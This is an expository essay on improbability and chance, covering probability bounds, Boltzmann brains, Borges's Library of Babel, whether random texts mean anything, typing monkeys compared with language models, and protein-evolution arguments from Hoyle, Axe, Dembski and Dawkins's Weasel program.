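| Source of the bound | Attempts allowed for | Negligible chance | A phrase this improbable on a 30-key typewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borel, human scale | 10^6 | 10^−6 | 4 characters |
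| Borel, terrestrial scale | 10^15 | 10^−15 | 10 characters |
| Borel, cosmic scale | 10^29, plus a margin | 10^−50 | 34 characters |
| Chimpanzees typing until the heat death | 6 × 10^112 | 10^−113 | 76 characters |
| Lloyd | 10^120 | 10^−120 | 81 characters |
| Dembski | 10^150 | 10^−150 | 102 characters |

The two cosmic counts differ by a factor of 10^30, but that adds only 21 characters to the text that random typing could be expected to produce. The weak point is therefore p, the estimated chance of success per attempt. A bound on the number of attempts is only as useful as that estimate, which usually assumes a blind search in which every outcome is equally likely. The main dispute over Dembski's use of his bound against evolution is whether this assumption holds for living things.

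### A shuffled deck

A pack of 52 cards can be arranged in about 8 × 10^67 orders, so each order has a chance of about 1.2 × 10^−68 of coming up in a thorough shuffle. This is far below Borel's cosmic threshold, yet every shuffle produces one of these orders. The National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, makes the same point with a computer that picks 100 random digits, where each possible sequence has a chance of 10^−100.

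Lévy's version is a lottery with a million tickets and one prize. If the organiser had to withdraw every ticket with less than a one in 100,000 chance of winning, he would have to withdraw them all, even though one of them was sure to win.

Cournot's principle holds because it concerns an event that we single out independently of the result. If someone writes down an order for a deck of cards and then shuffles, the cards will not match it. Ten billion people shuffling once a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^27 attempts, and the expected number of matches would be 5 × 10^−41. Copying down the order after the shuffle guarantees a match, so that match means nothing.

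Dembski requires only that the event fit an "independently given pattern", which need not be specified beforehand. This is reasonable, because people would be suspicious if a supposedly shuffled pack turned out to be sorted by suit and rank, even if nobody had predicted it. But it leaves room for cheating, because an ingenious person can find some pattern in almost any order.

One remedy is to count the patterns. Suppose we will be impressed by any order that someone can describe in English using at most twenty letters and spaces, such as "sorted by suit". There are about 4 × 10^28 strings of that length, most of them gibberish, so they can describe at most that many orders. The chance that a fair shuffle gives any of them is below 10^−39. Fifty characters would be too many, because there are more strings of that length than orders of the pack, so the count would no longer show that a match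 is unlikely. The target can therefore be large, and we can even recognise it after the shuffle, as long as something other than the result limits what could have counted.

When such an event occurs, it is strong evidence that the assumed chances were wrong. Lévy's example is a thousand coin tosses in which the number of heads differs from 500 by more than 200. With a fair coin, the chance of this is roughly 10^−37. Lévy wrote that unless it came after billions and billions of similar trials, one should conclude that something other than chance was at work. The result does not identify the other cause. A sorted pack of cards, for example, may be new and unshuffled, or a skilled dealer may have given it eight perfect riffle shuffles, which return 52 cards to their original order.

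### When time really is unlimited

These bounds no longer apply if N has no limit. In 1890 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that an isolated mechanical system confined to a bounded range of states will, from almost every starting state, eventually return as close as one likes to that state. This is the counterpart for gases of the infinite monkey theorem: in a sealed box that lasts forever, mixed gases will separate again infinitely many times.

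In 1895 Boltzmann discussed a cosmic version, which he credited to his assistant. Perhaps the universe is eternal and almost entirely in equilibrium, the state in which everything has mixed and nothing more happens. The orderly part we live in would then be a rare fluctuation.

But small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones. Physicists measure disorder by entropy, and the chance of finding a system in equilibrium with its entropy lowered by an amount S, in suitable units, is about e^(−S). Gathering n molecules in half a box lowers the entropy by 0.69n, so the chance is e^(−0.69n), which is again 2^−n. An ordered region big enough for many galaxies lowers entropy far more than one big enough for a single planet. Eddington argued in 1931 that if our world were a fluctuation, we should expect only as much order as the existence of mathematical physicists requires, and we see far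 more than that.

The observer that random motion is most likely to assemble is a lone brain, or something else able to think, in otherwise empty space. It would have false memories and would fall apart almost at once. Cosmologists have called such observers *Boltzmann brains* since 2004.

Boltzmann brains became a problem for modern physics after 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never dilutes. If that is right, the stars will burn out, the remaining matter will thin away, and the universe will approach an empty state called de Sitter space. This state has a temperature of about 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero and, on the usual account, keeps it forever. The chance that a fluctuation will produce an object of energy E in surroundings at temperature T is about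 e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. For a 1.5-kilogram brain, this is about one in 10^(2 × 10^69).

That number is negligible over any finite wait, but the wait here is endless. The region of space that grew out of our surroundings will produce a finite number of ordinary observers before its stars die. Brains will keep appearing there at a tiny but constant rate, so they will eventually outnumber the ordinary observers by any given factor. Similarly, in a world of immortal monkeys, printers would produce a finite number of copies of *Hamlet* before they stopped, and the monkeys would eventually produce far more.

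Some cosmologies avoid this consequence. If the present vacuum is unstable and decays soon enough, there is no endless future in which the brains can form. The physicist Don Page argued in 2006 that avoiding them might require a decay within about 20 billion years, because expansion keeps creating new space for brains to appear in. In theories of eternal inflation, where new universes form without end, there are infinitely many brains and infinitely many ordinary observers. Which kind predominates depends on the order in which one counts them, and physicists have not agreed on the right order.

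Given endless time, chance fluctuations also produce brains with exactly our present impressions, including that of a large and orderly world and the memory of having just checked that it persists from one moment to the next. We therefore can't use those impressions to rule out that we are Boltzmann brains. On a theory of this kind, most of the observers who have them are fluctuations.

The physicist Sean Carroll accepts this in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) and argues that such a theory undermines its own evidence. We believe in the cosmological constant because of telescopes, textbooks and memories. If the resulting theory implies that nearly everyone with our impressions is a random fluctuation, then we probably are too, and our memories of telescopes have no connection with any real telescope. Carroll calls such a theory "cognitively unstable", meaning that it cannot both be true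 and be something we have good reason to believe. He concludes that we should give such theories very little credence and look for others that fit the same observations.

One objection to the step from "most observers like us are brains" to "we are probably brains" is that nobody selected us at random from all the observers in the universe, as James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argue in *Are We Typical?* (2007). If a theory implied that Jupiter had far more inhabitants than Earth, the fact that we are human would be no evidence against it. This argument is persuasive for creatures we can tell apart from ourselves, but less so for Boltzmann brains with exactly our impressions, because we can't use those impressions to work out which we are. Anyone who refuses to reason from the relative numbers of observers needs some other basis for confidence that they are not a Boltzmann brain.

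Some philosophers deny that the brains share our evidence. On their view, someone who has looked through a telescope has evidence that a brain with a false memory of doing so lacks, even if neither can feel the difference. If they are right, Carroll's argument fails at its first step. But their view implies that people can have evidence without being able to tell from the inside that they have it, which many philosophers reject.

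A third objection is that the theory's instability doesn't make it false. Telescope observations support the theory, but the theory gives us reason to distrust them. If we drop the theory, that reason disappears and the observations support it again. This circular reasoning doesn't show that the universe differs from what the theory describes, and Carroll concedes that he has no disproof. His argument is best taken as advice about which theories to work with, and it gives physicists a reason to check whether the troublesome prediction really follows.

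Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack had already argued in 2014 that an empty universe may not keep producing fluctuations. On their account, a quantum fluctuation is the spread of results that a measuring device would record, not an event that happens by itself in empty space. Once de Sitter space has settled down, it contains no such device and nothing in it changes. If they are right, the number of attempts stops growing when the universe becomes empty, however long it lasts.

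## The library that contains every text

A monkey needs so much time because it types one text after another. Several writers have removed the wait by imagining a collection that already contains every possible text. If the books have a fixed length and a fixed alphabet, the collection is finite and is the same as the monkey's search space.

The idea goes back to the Greek atomists, who held that the world came from atoms colliding by chance. Aristotle illustrated their theory by noting that a tragedy and a comedy are made of the same letters. In 45 BC Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods* used letters to argue against the atomists. One of its speakers says that anyone who believes the world formed by chance should also believe that countless copies of the twenty-one Latin letters, shaken out on the ground, could spell the *Annals* of Ennius, a Roman epic. He doubts that chance could produce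 even one verse.

The opening line of the *Annals* has 37 letters, so a random row of letters has about a one in 10^49 chance of matching it. No Roman would have lived to see a match, although the chimpanzees typing until the heat death of the universe could expect to produce a little over two lines. But the atomists believed that countless worlds form and perish, which allowed far more attempts than a few throws of letters on the ground. The comparison also requires chance to produce one particular poem, when the atomists needed it to produce only some orderly world.

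In another dialogue, *Cicero on Divination* (Loeb edition, 1923), Cicero's brother Quintus concedes that chance can produce more. He says paint flung at a panel may form the outline of a face but not a masterpiece, and a hog may trace the letter A with its snout but will not write a tragedy. Four knucklebones may land with four different faces up, which the Romans called a Venus throw, but he adds that nobody makes a hundred Venus throws in a row. If the four faces are equally likely, the chance of one Venus throw is 3/32, and the chance of a hundred in a row is about 10^−103.

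By the eighteenth century the scattered letters were a cliché. Jonathan Swift included them in *A Tritical Essay Upon the Faculties of the Mind*, a parody made up of commonplaces, which he dated to 1707 and published in 1711 (Rumbold, 2021). In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726; Standard Ebooks edition), he invented a machine for producing text by chance. A professor has pasted every word of his language, in all its forms, onto small wooden blocks in a frame twenty feet square. Forty pupils turn iron handles to shuffle the blocks. Thirty-six of them then read the rows, and whenever they find three or four words that could be part of a sentence, they dictate them to the other four. The professor has filled several folio volumes with these fragments and means to piece them together into a complete body of all arts and sciences.

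Swift's engine is more likely than a monkey to produce readable text because it shuffles whole words, and the professor has calculated the usual proportions of nouns, verbs and particles in books. His pupils also recognise fragments of sense and keep them. But they can judge only whether the words fit together, not whether the resulting sentences are true, so the professor's encyclopaedia would be no more reliable than the random arrangements it came from.

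In 1893 Lewis Carroll observed that a language with finitely many words has finitely many possible books, so authors would soon ask *which* book to write instead of *what* book. *The Universal Library* (Lasswitz, 1904) counts the possible books using characters instead of words. Its Professor Wallhausen allows 100 different characters and a million characters per volume, which gives 100^1,000,000, or 10^2,000,000, volumes. They include the lost works of Tacitus, every future railway timetable and everything the professor's niece will ever say.

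*The Total Library* (Borges, 1939), first published in Spanish as *La Biblioteca Total*, traces this history from the atomists onwards. Borges credits Lasswitz with an alphabet of 25 symbols, but that number is Borges's own. He also says Lasswitz urged people to produce the library by machine, but the professor in Lasswitz's story concludes the opposite, that "the volume we require we must produce ourselves".

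### The size of Babel

Two years later Borges turned the essay into a story. The universe of Borges, in *The Library of Babel* (1941), is an endless honeycomb of hexagonal rooms lined with books. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line, which makes 1,312,000 characters. The alphabet has 22 letters, a comma, a full stop and a space. One copy of every possible book makes

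25^1,312,000 ≈ 2 × 10^1,834,097 books.

That number has more digits than a book has characters. If we pack a thousand volumes into each cubic metre, as Lasswitz's professor does, the observable universe has room for about 4 × 10^83 of them, a negligible fraction of the total. The narrator says that each book has several hundred thousand near-copies that differ only in a letter or a comma, but this is an underestimate. Any of the 1,312,000 characters could be replaced by any of 24 others, so each book has 31,488,000 near-copies that differ in exactly one character.

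Readers have usually found the library horrifying because so little of it makes sense, and Saleem, in *Solving The Library of Babel*, points to the tiny chance of finding even one readable line. Claude Shannon estimated the unpredictability of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which implies a chance between 10^−97 and 10^−80 for a full line of 80 characters. Borges's librarians are therefore extraordinarily lucky, since one of them has seen a book that repeats the letters MCV from beginning to end and another found two pages of continuous prose.

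### Why owning it gives nobody a text

When the librarians learn that their library is complete, they rejoice, since the answer to every question must be on some shelf. But a librarian who pulls down a book at random has one chance in 25^1,312,000 of getting the one she wants. A sect in the story tries instead to compose the missing books by throwing dice, and the authorities suppress it. Its members had exactly the same chance of success as librarians who searched at random, so having every book on the shelves made the right one no easier to get.

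Directions to a book in this library would be about as long as the book itself. Suppose every book has its own shelf mark, written in the same 25 symbols. There are 25 marks of one symbol, 625 of two, and so on, but all the marks shorter than a book are enough for only one book in 24. The rest need marks at least as long as the books themselves. Even in the best possible system, marks would be only about 0.04 of a character shorter than the books on average. Ordinary libraries can use short marks because they hold so few of the possible books. Six symbols are enough to give each of 130 million books its own mark.

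Some books can be identified by much shorter marks than the average. For example, "MCV repeated to the end" is enough to name one book. English prose is also fairly predictable, and on Shannon's estimates a well-designed code could shrink the mark of an English book to between 13% and 28% of its length. But someone would need the text to work out the mark, and a detailed knowledge of English to turn the mark back into the text, and the library provides neither.

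Electric Literature's *Putting Borges’ Infinite Library On the Internet* recounts how a working version of the library came to exist online. Visitors to libraryofbabel.info can enter any passage of up to 3,200 characters, in lower-case letters and simple punctuation, and find where it appears in the library. The site calculates each page from its address with a reversible formula instead of storing it, and the address is about as long as the page.

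A catalogue would not help a reader find a book either. The library must contain its own catalogue, as Lasswitz noted, but it also contains every wrong one, so the reader would first have to find the right one. Borges's librarians consider looking up book A's location in book B, book B's location in book C, and so on without end.

The reader's remaining option is to open books and test them. A test lets her recognize the right book when she reaches it, but doesn't reduce the number she has to open. How much it narrows the choice depends on what she already knows.

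| What the reader can check | Books that pass |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^1,834,097 |
| That the book is fluent English | 10^237,000 to 10^513,000 |
| That it opens with all of *Hamlet* and continues in fluent English | 10^208,000 to 10^451,000 |
| That it matches a copy she already owns, character for character | 1 |

A test that singles out one book must specify all 1,312,000 of its characters, so the information comes from the test rather than the library. Someone who already has a copy at home can recognise the matching volume but doesn't need it. A reader who can only tell good English from bad is left with a vast number of fluent books that contradict one another. Lasswitz's editor cancels his subscription for this reason. He would find countless volumes presented as the true history of the German Empire in the twentieth century, and in 1904 he could not have told from the text which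 was right.

Some tests are much shorter than the texts they identify. Borges's 1939 list of the library's contents includes a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which no mathematician then had. A fairly short computer program can check a proof written in a formal language, and its programmer doesn't need to know the proof. "The first book in alphabetical order that the program accepts" would then be a short name for a long book, though the reader would still have to search for it. Developers who use programs to check a language model's answers also rely on verifying an answer being easier than finding one.

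### Whether a chance text means anything

Suppose a monkey does type a readable sentence, and somebody finds it. Philosophers and literary critics disagree about whether it says anything.

Hilary Putnam (1981), in *Reason, Truth and History*, imagined an ant crawling over sand and leaving a track that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it had never seen him or a picture of him and had no intention of depicting anyone. He concluded that resemblance is not enough to make one thing represent another. He also argued that if monkeys hitting keys at random produced what looked like a perfect description of trees, their words would not refer to trees, because the words would have no causal connection with trees. On this view, a lone brain that formed by chance in empty space, with false memories of telescopes, would not be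 thinking about telescopes.

One reply is that a person can photograph the ant's track, print it on a poster and use it as a picture of Churchill. Putnam can accept this, because the person then supplies the connection that the ant lacked. A likeness can also have consequences without any such connection. In *Coincidental Generation*, Suchow and Gürkan (2023) argue that every portrait from an AI face generator will resemble some real person outside its training data. People seem to compare faces along only 7 to 12 dimensions, so the faces of some 200 billion past, present and future humans lie close together in that space. By their formula, the distance from a generated face to the nearest real one is typically between 2% and 11% of the width of the space. The formula assumes that faces are evenly spread, which is doubtful. But the legal worry remains even if only some of the portraits have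 a living double, because a woman who finds her face in an advertisement may object even though the picture doesn't refer to her.

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took Putnam's side of the question further in *Against Theory* (1982). They imagine a walker on a beach who sees marks in the sand that spell the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal". A wave washes up and, as it retreats, leaves the second stanza underneath. Knapp and Michaels argue that the marks are a poem if someone is behind them, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, but that if they are an accident of erosion, they are not even words, only "accidental likenesses of language". On this view, anyone who reads the marks as a poem is already assuming they have an author.

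The usual objection is that a sentence has a meaning in English whatever anyone meant by it. If a printer drops the "not" from "Do not enter", the sign means that people may enter, though nobody intended that. This works well for the sign, which somebody put up for English readers, but it is harder to apply to the marks left by the wave, because nothing about them determines that they are English. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and a monkey that types it has typed neither word in particular. Borges's librarian says that any string in his books may mean something terrible in some unknown language, and he asks whether the reader is sure of understanding his language. So a chance text can have a meaning relative to a language, but the reader picks the language.

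Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin (1986) held in *Interpretation and Identity* that a work of literature is just its text. Their main example was another Borges story, in which a modern Frenchman named Pierre Menard sets out to write, without copying, some chapters that match *Don Quixote* word for word. They thought Menard only produces another copy of Cervantes's text. On their view, a monkey's replica would be as much an instance of *Don Quixote* as Cervantes's manuscript, and open to all the same interpretations.

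Arthur Danto argued in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) that Menard's chapters would be a different work from Cervantes's. Spanish that came naturally to Cervantes is an affectation in Menard, and the same sentence can be ironic from one writer and sincere from the other. Goodman and Elgin can answer that these are different interpretations of one work. Gérard Genette, in *The Work of Art* (1997), dismissed the monkey example as assuming what it was supposed to prove. Jorge Gracia, in *Texts* (1996), raised a more awkward problem about authorship. If Shakespeare is the author of the monkey's *Hamlet*, it is unclear who the author would be if the monkey had finished before Shakespeare was born.

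Goodman and Elgin seem right for someone who wants to read or stage the play, since a perfect copy will serve however it came about. But a text's origin matters to a reader who wants to learn something from it. If a monkey types "the bridge is out", the sentence is no evidence about the bridge, even if we grant that it means what it normally does in English, because the monkey was just as likely to type it with the bridge intact.

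### Monkeys and language models

Commentators now apply the comparison to language models, which produce text by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word at random according to calculated probabilities. One blog post is titled *LLMs Are the Monkeys That Finally Typed Shakespeare*. Early in 2026, Moltbook prompted the comparison. Millennium Post's *Agentic Moment* describes it as a social network on which AI agents post, vote and philosophise while humans may only watch. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, compared reading such places to walking into a conversation without knowing what the people are talking about.

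Nitin Pai's February 2026 column, *AI bots on MoltBook sound impressive but hype around AI distracts us*, opens with two ways to produce a line of Shakespeare: Shakespeare can write it, or a monkey can type forever. Pai warns that enough AI agents together will spout Shakespeare or philosophy, and that this is not sentience. Pai would rather discuss what the agents are useful for, such as negotiating contracts and perhaps drafting laws.

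Random typing by monkeys is a poor explanation for the agents' fluent talk, though such talk doesn't prove sentience. On Shannon's estimates, a random string of 100 letters and spaces has at most about a 10^−104 chance of being fluent English, so no number of monkeys that could fit on a computer network would produce a single post. One trained agent writes a fluent post on nearly every attempt, and adding more agents has little effect on that.

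A language model differs from the monkey in its sampling distribution. Training fits the model's probabilities to an enormous quantity of human writing, so its text is random only in that it is drawn from those probabilities. *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys* (2025) calculates the effect of a similar change, using an "educated" monkey that types only text with the statistics of real English. The calculation uses a theorem of information theory, which states that almost all of the probability for long texts falls on a comparatively small set of typical ones, each about equally likely. The educated monkey picks from that set. It needs 73,000 years to type a line from *The Merry Wives of Windsor*, "Better three hours too soon than a minute too late", while an ordinary monkey needs 2.7 × 10^63 years. Even the educated monkey would need 10^42,277 years to type *Hamlet*, so a model that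 recites a whole scene of Shakespeare has almost certainly seen it in training.

Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate dispute, which Putnam anticipated. He imagined a machine that could converse about apples but had no senses, and compared its talk to the ant's track. The machine was linked to real apples through its programmers, but he thought this link too weak for its words to refer to them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, replied that people can refer to Peano or Shakespeare without having met them, because they learned the names through a chain of speakers that leads back to the person named. A model trained on human writing, unlike the ant or the monkey, may belong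 to the same chain.

Knapp and Michaels also discussed speaking computers, and a causal chain would not have satisfied them. They held that language without intention does not exist, so they thought the only real question was whether a computer can intend anything.

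## Proteins, evolution and the Weasel program

A protein that forms by chance works whether or not anyone notices, while a sentence typed by chance may need a reader to give it meaning. Proteins do most of the chemical work in a cell. Each is a chain of amino acids, whose order determines how the chain folds and what it can do. Amino acids come in 20 kinds, so a protein is a text in a 20-letter alphabet. A typical *enzyme*, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, has perhaps 200 letters, so its search space contains 20^200, or about 10^260, sequences.

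Some critics of evolution conclude from such numbers that chance could never have produced the proteins that living things use. Most biologists agree that chance alone could not have produced them, but deny that evolution works by chance alone.

### Hoyle's tornado

The British astronomer Fred Hoyle came to the problem through his work on interstellar dust, which he believed to be largely organic. In *The Universe*, Hoyle (1981) recalls moving the origin of life from the Earth to the comets, which gave it perhaps a million times more scope, and then to the whole galaxy, which gave it another 100 billion times more. He decided that this was still too little, because life uses more than 2,000 enzymes, and each can be put together wrongly in more ways than there are atoms in the visible galaxies.

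Hoyle's best-known figure is a chance of 10^−40,000, which he first published in 1980, according to a passage quoted in *The Anthropic Principle and the Duration of the Cosmological Past*. He and his colleague Chandra Wickramasinghe supposed that only ten to twenty positions in each enzyme need a particular amino acid, and put the chance of forming one enzyme at 10^−20. (Fifteen fixed positions would give 20^−15, or 3 × 10^−20.) The chance of all 2,000 enzymes forming in a single trial is then (10^−20)^2,000, or 10^−40,000. Considering the whole galaxy instead of the Earth alone removes only 17 of those 40,000 zeros.

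Hoyle used the typing monkeys too, according to Was Darwin Wrong?, a website on the evolution debate. He also compared forming one protein to solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded, which would take 300 times the age of the Earth at one move per second. The cube has about 4 × 10^19 positions, so the chance of hitting the solved one at random is close to his 10^−20. Ebon Musings' *The Tornado in the Junkyard* quotes his comparison for life as a whole, from his 1983 book *The Intelligent Universe*, in which a whirlwind blows through a junkyard full of aircraft parts and leaves behind a Boeing 747, ready to fly.

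Nearly all the 40,000 zeros come from the assumption that the enzymes must appear together. Suppose instead that each trial makes one attempt at every enzyme still missing, and that something preserves each enzyme once it appears. The full set then takes about 8 × 10^20 trials on average, about eight times as many as a single enzyme. Hoyle also required one particular set of enzymes. *Was Darwin Wrong?* takes a better question from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who asks how likely it is to find any set of enzymes that could drive the necessary reactions.

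Living cells preserve useful changes by copying their genes, which is why the biologist John Maynard Smith answered Hoyle's tornado analogy by saying that "no biologist imagines that complex structures arise in a single step". But Hoyle was talking about the origin of life, before anything could copy itself. Korthof (1999), who traced the analogy through dozens of books, complains that Darwin's defenders tend to miss this. Talk.Origins Archive's *Index to Creationist Claims* (2004) does recognise that Hoyle applied it to the origin of life.

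Hoyle had also anticipated the reply that life began with small enzymes, which were simple enough to arise by chance and improved later. He called this deceitful, because the improbability was "simply being concealed in the behavior of the environment". He argued that something in the environment must favor each improvement, and he asked what it was.

### One sequence in 10^77

Hoyle guessed how many positions in an enzyme matter, and the molecular biologist Douglas Axe, later a leading advocate of intelligent design, tried to find out by experiment. His *Estimating the Prevalence of Protein Sequences Adopting Functional Enzyme Folds* (2004) examined a section of about 150 amino acids in an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin. He took a weakened version of the enzyme and randomly replaced a cluster of ten amino acids, keeping to the fold's usual pattern of water-repelling and water-attracting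 ones. He tested whether bacteria with the altered enzyme could survive the drug, and repeated the experiment with three more clusters.

From these results Axe estimated that about one in 10^64 sequences with the right pattern would work, or about one in 20,000 for each group of ten positions. After allowing for the rarity of suitable patterns and for other folds that could do the same job, he estimated that as few as one sequence in 10^77 performs a given function of this kind. The Earth has held about 10^40 cells in its history. If each had made one random sequence, the expected number of working sequences would be 10^−37.

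Axe used a weakened enzyme because a normal one is stable enough to keep working after some damaging changes, which would hide their effects. Critics answer that an enzyme close to failure will fail after almost any change, so his method makes working sequences look rarer than they are. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors, because he extrapolated from 40 positions to the rest of the protein. If the true rate of working sequences were one in 2,000 per group of ten positions, his estimate of 10^−64 would become 10^−49.

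Even if 10^−77 is right, it is a target share, which equals the chance of success only under uniform blind search. Evolution seldom starts from a random sequence. More often, a cell makes a spare copy of a gene, and the copy changes. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, points out that the proteins with which people see red and green are about 96% alike, so one can evolve from the other fairly easily, even if either would be hard to make from scratch. Gyges compares the creationist calculation to a claim that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. This argument doesn't fully answer Axe, since the first protein with a given fold had no relative with that fold to start from.

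### Dembski's design argument

William Dembski's version of the argument is meant to cover any improbable structure, in biology or elsewhere. He infers that somebody designed an outcome if it has *specified complexity*, which means that it fits a pattern with a short description and its chance of arising without design is below his bound of 10^−150.

That chance must account for every unguided process that might have produced the structure, including natural selection. In *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski's main example is the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim. He supposed that a cell assembles 250 protein parts by drawing at random from its 4,289 kinds of protein, and that 500 of those kinds would be acceptable at each draw. The chance is (500/4,289)^250, or about 4 × 10^−234. But no biologist believes that flagella arose this way. In a review of the book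 quoted by Korthof, the biologist Brian Charlesworth called specified complexity a variant of Hoyle's tornado.

Dembski left out selection because, he argued, a flagellum with a part missing doesn't work, so selection would have had nothing to preserve along the way. He took this premise from the biochemist Michael Behe. But a subset of such parts can be useful before the whole exists, by doing a different job. About ten of the flagellum's proteins closely resemble parts of a molecular syringe that some bacteria use to inject toxins.

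### The Weasel program

Richard Dawkins wrote the Weasel program to show how much faster a search becomes if it preserves partial successes. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) he gives the monkey one line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and the typewriter has 27 keys, so there are 27^28, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible strings. A computer that had tried ten million of them every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 4 × 10^−16 chance of finding the line.

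Dawkins's program starts from a random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional random errors. It picks the copy most like the target, however slight the resemblance, and copies that one in turn. The run he printed took 43 generations. The first time he tried it, the program finished in about half an hour.

A simplified version makes the speed easy to calculate. Start with 28 random characters, and in each round lock the correct ones and redraw the rest. A wrong character has a 1/27 chance of coming right in each round. When k characters are still wrong, the next correct one therefore takes about 27/k rounds to appear, and the total is about

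27 × (1/28 + 1/27 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 27 × 3.93 ≈ 106 rounds.

This is slightly too high, since several characters can become correct in the same round. After t rounds each character has had t + 1 draws, so the chance that all 28 are correct is (1 − (26/27)^(t+1))^28. The average from this formula is about 104 rounds.

Doubling the length of the phrase would raise the number of possible strings from 10^40 to 10^80 but would add only 18 rounds to this search. A text as long as Shakespeare's complete works would take about 420 rounds.

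In Dawkins's own program, any character could change in any generation, right or wrong, although critics including Dembski have described the program as locking correct letters in place. Correct letters persisted because some copies in each generation had no harmful errors. Dawkins didn't publish his settings, but suppose each generation has 100 copies and each character has a 5% chance of changing. Each copy then has a 24% chance of keeping all 28 characters, so practically every generation contains at least one copy as good as its parent.

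Critics complain, correctly, that the program contains the answer before it starts. Like Jesse Anderson's virtual monkeys, which relied on a stored copy of Shakespeare's works, it can find only what the programmer has supplied. Dawkins admitted this in the same book, calling the model "misleading in important ways" because evolution has no distant target. In nature, a variant survives if it reproduces well now, whatever its descendants may become.

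The Weasel program therefore shows that cumulative selection is fast when it favours every step towards the goal, but it cannot show that such steps exist in nature. To find out whether they do, researchers have run searches without specifying the answer in advance.

### Searching random proteins

In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) investigated how common useful proteins are among random ones. They made 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that bound to ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. They chose the task but did not specify a target sequence.

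The experimenters used a technique called mRNA display to find the few proteins that stick to ATP among trillions that don't. *High throughput sequencing of in vitro selections of mRNA-displayed peptides* explains the technique. Cells build proteins from instructions written in RNA. In mRNA display, a small molecule called puromycin joins each new protein to the RNA strand that encodes it. The experimenters wash away the proteins that don't stick to ATP, copy the RNA attached to the rest, make new proteins from the copies, and repeat.

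*Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* reports that the search produced four ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any known biological protein. Four successes in 6 × 10^12 proteins is one in 1.5 trillion. Because the procedure loses some working proteins, the estimated frequency is higher, about one in 10^11. A blind search can readily find proteins this rare, although Szostak remarks in ASBMB's *Close to a miracle* that "getting function from randomness is hard." A gram of such random proteins contains more than 10^19 molecules.

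Counting only the letters that matter helps explain why the share is so large. Christoph Adami's *Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life* (2014) calculates from the raw count that finding an ATP binder is as hard as getting about 9.4 amino acids exactly right, although the random stretch is 80 amino acids long. *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) makes the general point that the chance of finding a working sequence depends on how much information it needs, rather than on its length.

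The figure of one in 10^11 may be too generous. Some of the early proteins seem to have used their attached RNA to help hold on to the ATP. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* found that, unlike many natural proteins, one descendant of the original proteins stays folded and dissolved only at high concentrations of the molecule it binds. Binding a molecule is also easier than speeding up a reaction, so the figure doesn't contradict Axe's estimate for enzymes.

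Six years later Seelig and Szostak obtained an enzyme by a similar method. Pohorille (2007), in *Potential Origin of Primordial Protein Enzymes*, says they started with 4 trillion variants of one small natural protein, with two of its loops randomised. The enzyme they found joins strands of RNA, which the original protein could not do. This search began from a protein that already folded, as evolution usually does.

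For simpler tasks, a large share of random sequences can work. In *Random sequences rapidly evolve into de novo promoters*, Yona, Alm and Gore (2018) replaced the stretch of DNA that switches on a gene for digesting lactose in the gut bacterium *E. coli* with random sequences of about 100 letters. About 10% of these worked as a switch straight away, and about 60% could match the natural one after a single mutation. Knopp and colleagues (2019) put random genes into the same species and found three short proteins that raised its resistance to certain antibiotics by up to 48 times. These proteins lodge in the cell's membrane and let less of the drug in.

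| Task | Length of sequence | Share that succeeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a gene | 100 DNA letters | 1 in 10 | Direct test |
| Binding ATP | 80 amino acids | 1 in 10^11 | Search of 6 × 10^12 proteins |
| Working as an enzyme, according to Hoyle | 200 amino acids | 1 in 10^20 | Guess that 10 to 20 positions matter |
| Working as an enzyme, according to Axe | 150 amino acids | 1 in 10^77 | Extrapolation from 40 positions |

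The results also depend on how often each amino acid is drawn. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* randomised 28 positions in a small protein section that binds other proteins. One library used mainly amino acids thought to have been available early in life's history, and another used mainly later ones. The share of working sequences rose after three rounds of selection in the first library, but not after five in the second. In a theoretical example, Adami considers an HIV enzyme that has a 20^−75 chance of arising if every amino acid is equally likely to be drawn. If the supply were biased towards the amino acids the enzyme needs, so that each position was half as unpredictable, the chance would rise by a factor of about 10^64.

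Researchers now routinely search larger libraries. *De Novo Single-Stranded RNA-Binding Peptides Discovered by Codon-Restricted mRNA Display*, published in 2023, describes mRNA display as widely used on libraries of more than 10^13 molecules. But if only one in 10^77 sequences can perform a task, a library of that size would almost certainly contain none of them, so such searches can't test Axe's figure directly.

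### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Keefe and Szostak still decided what counted as success. In an experiment that Richard Lenski of Michigan State University began in 1988, the bacteria have only had to reproduce. He bred twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor, and his laboratory moves them to fresh sugary broth every day, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample they can later revive.

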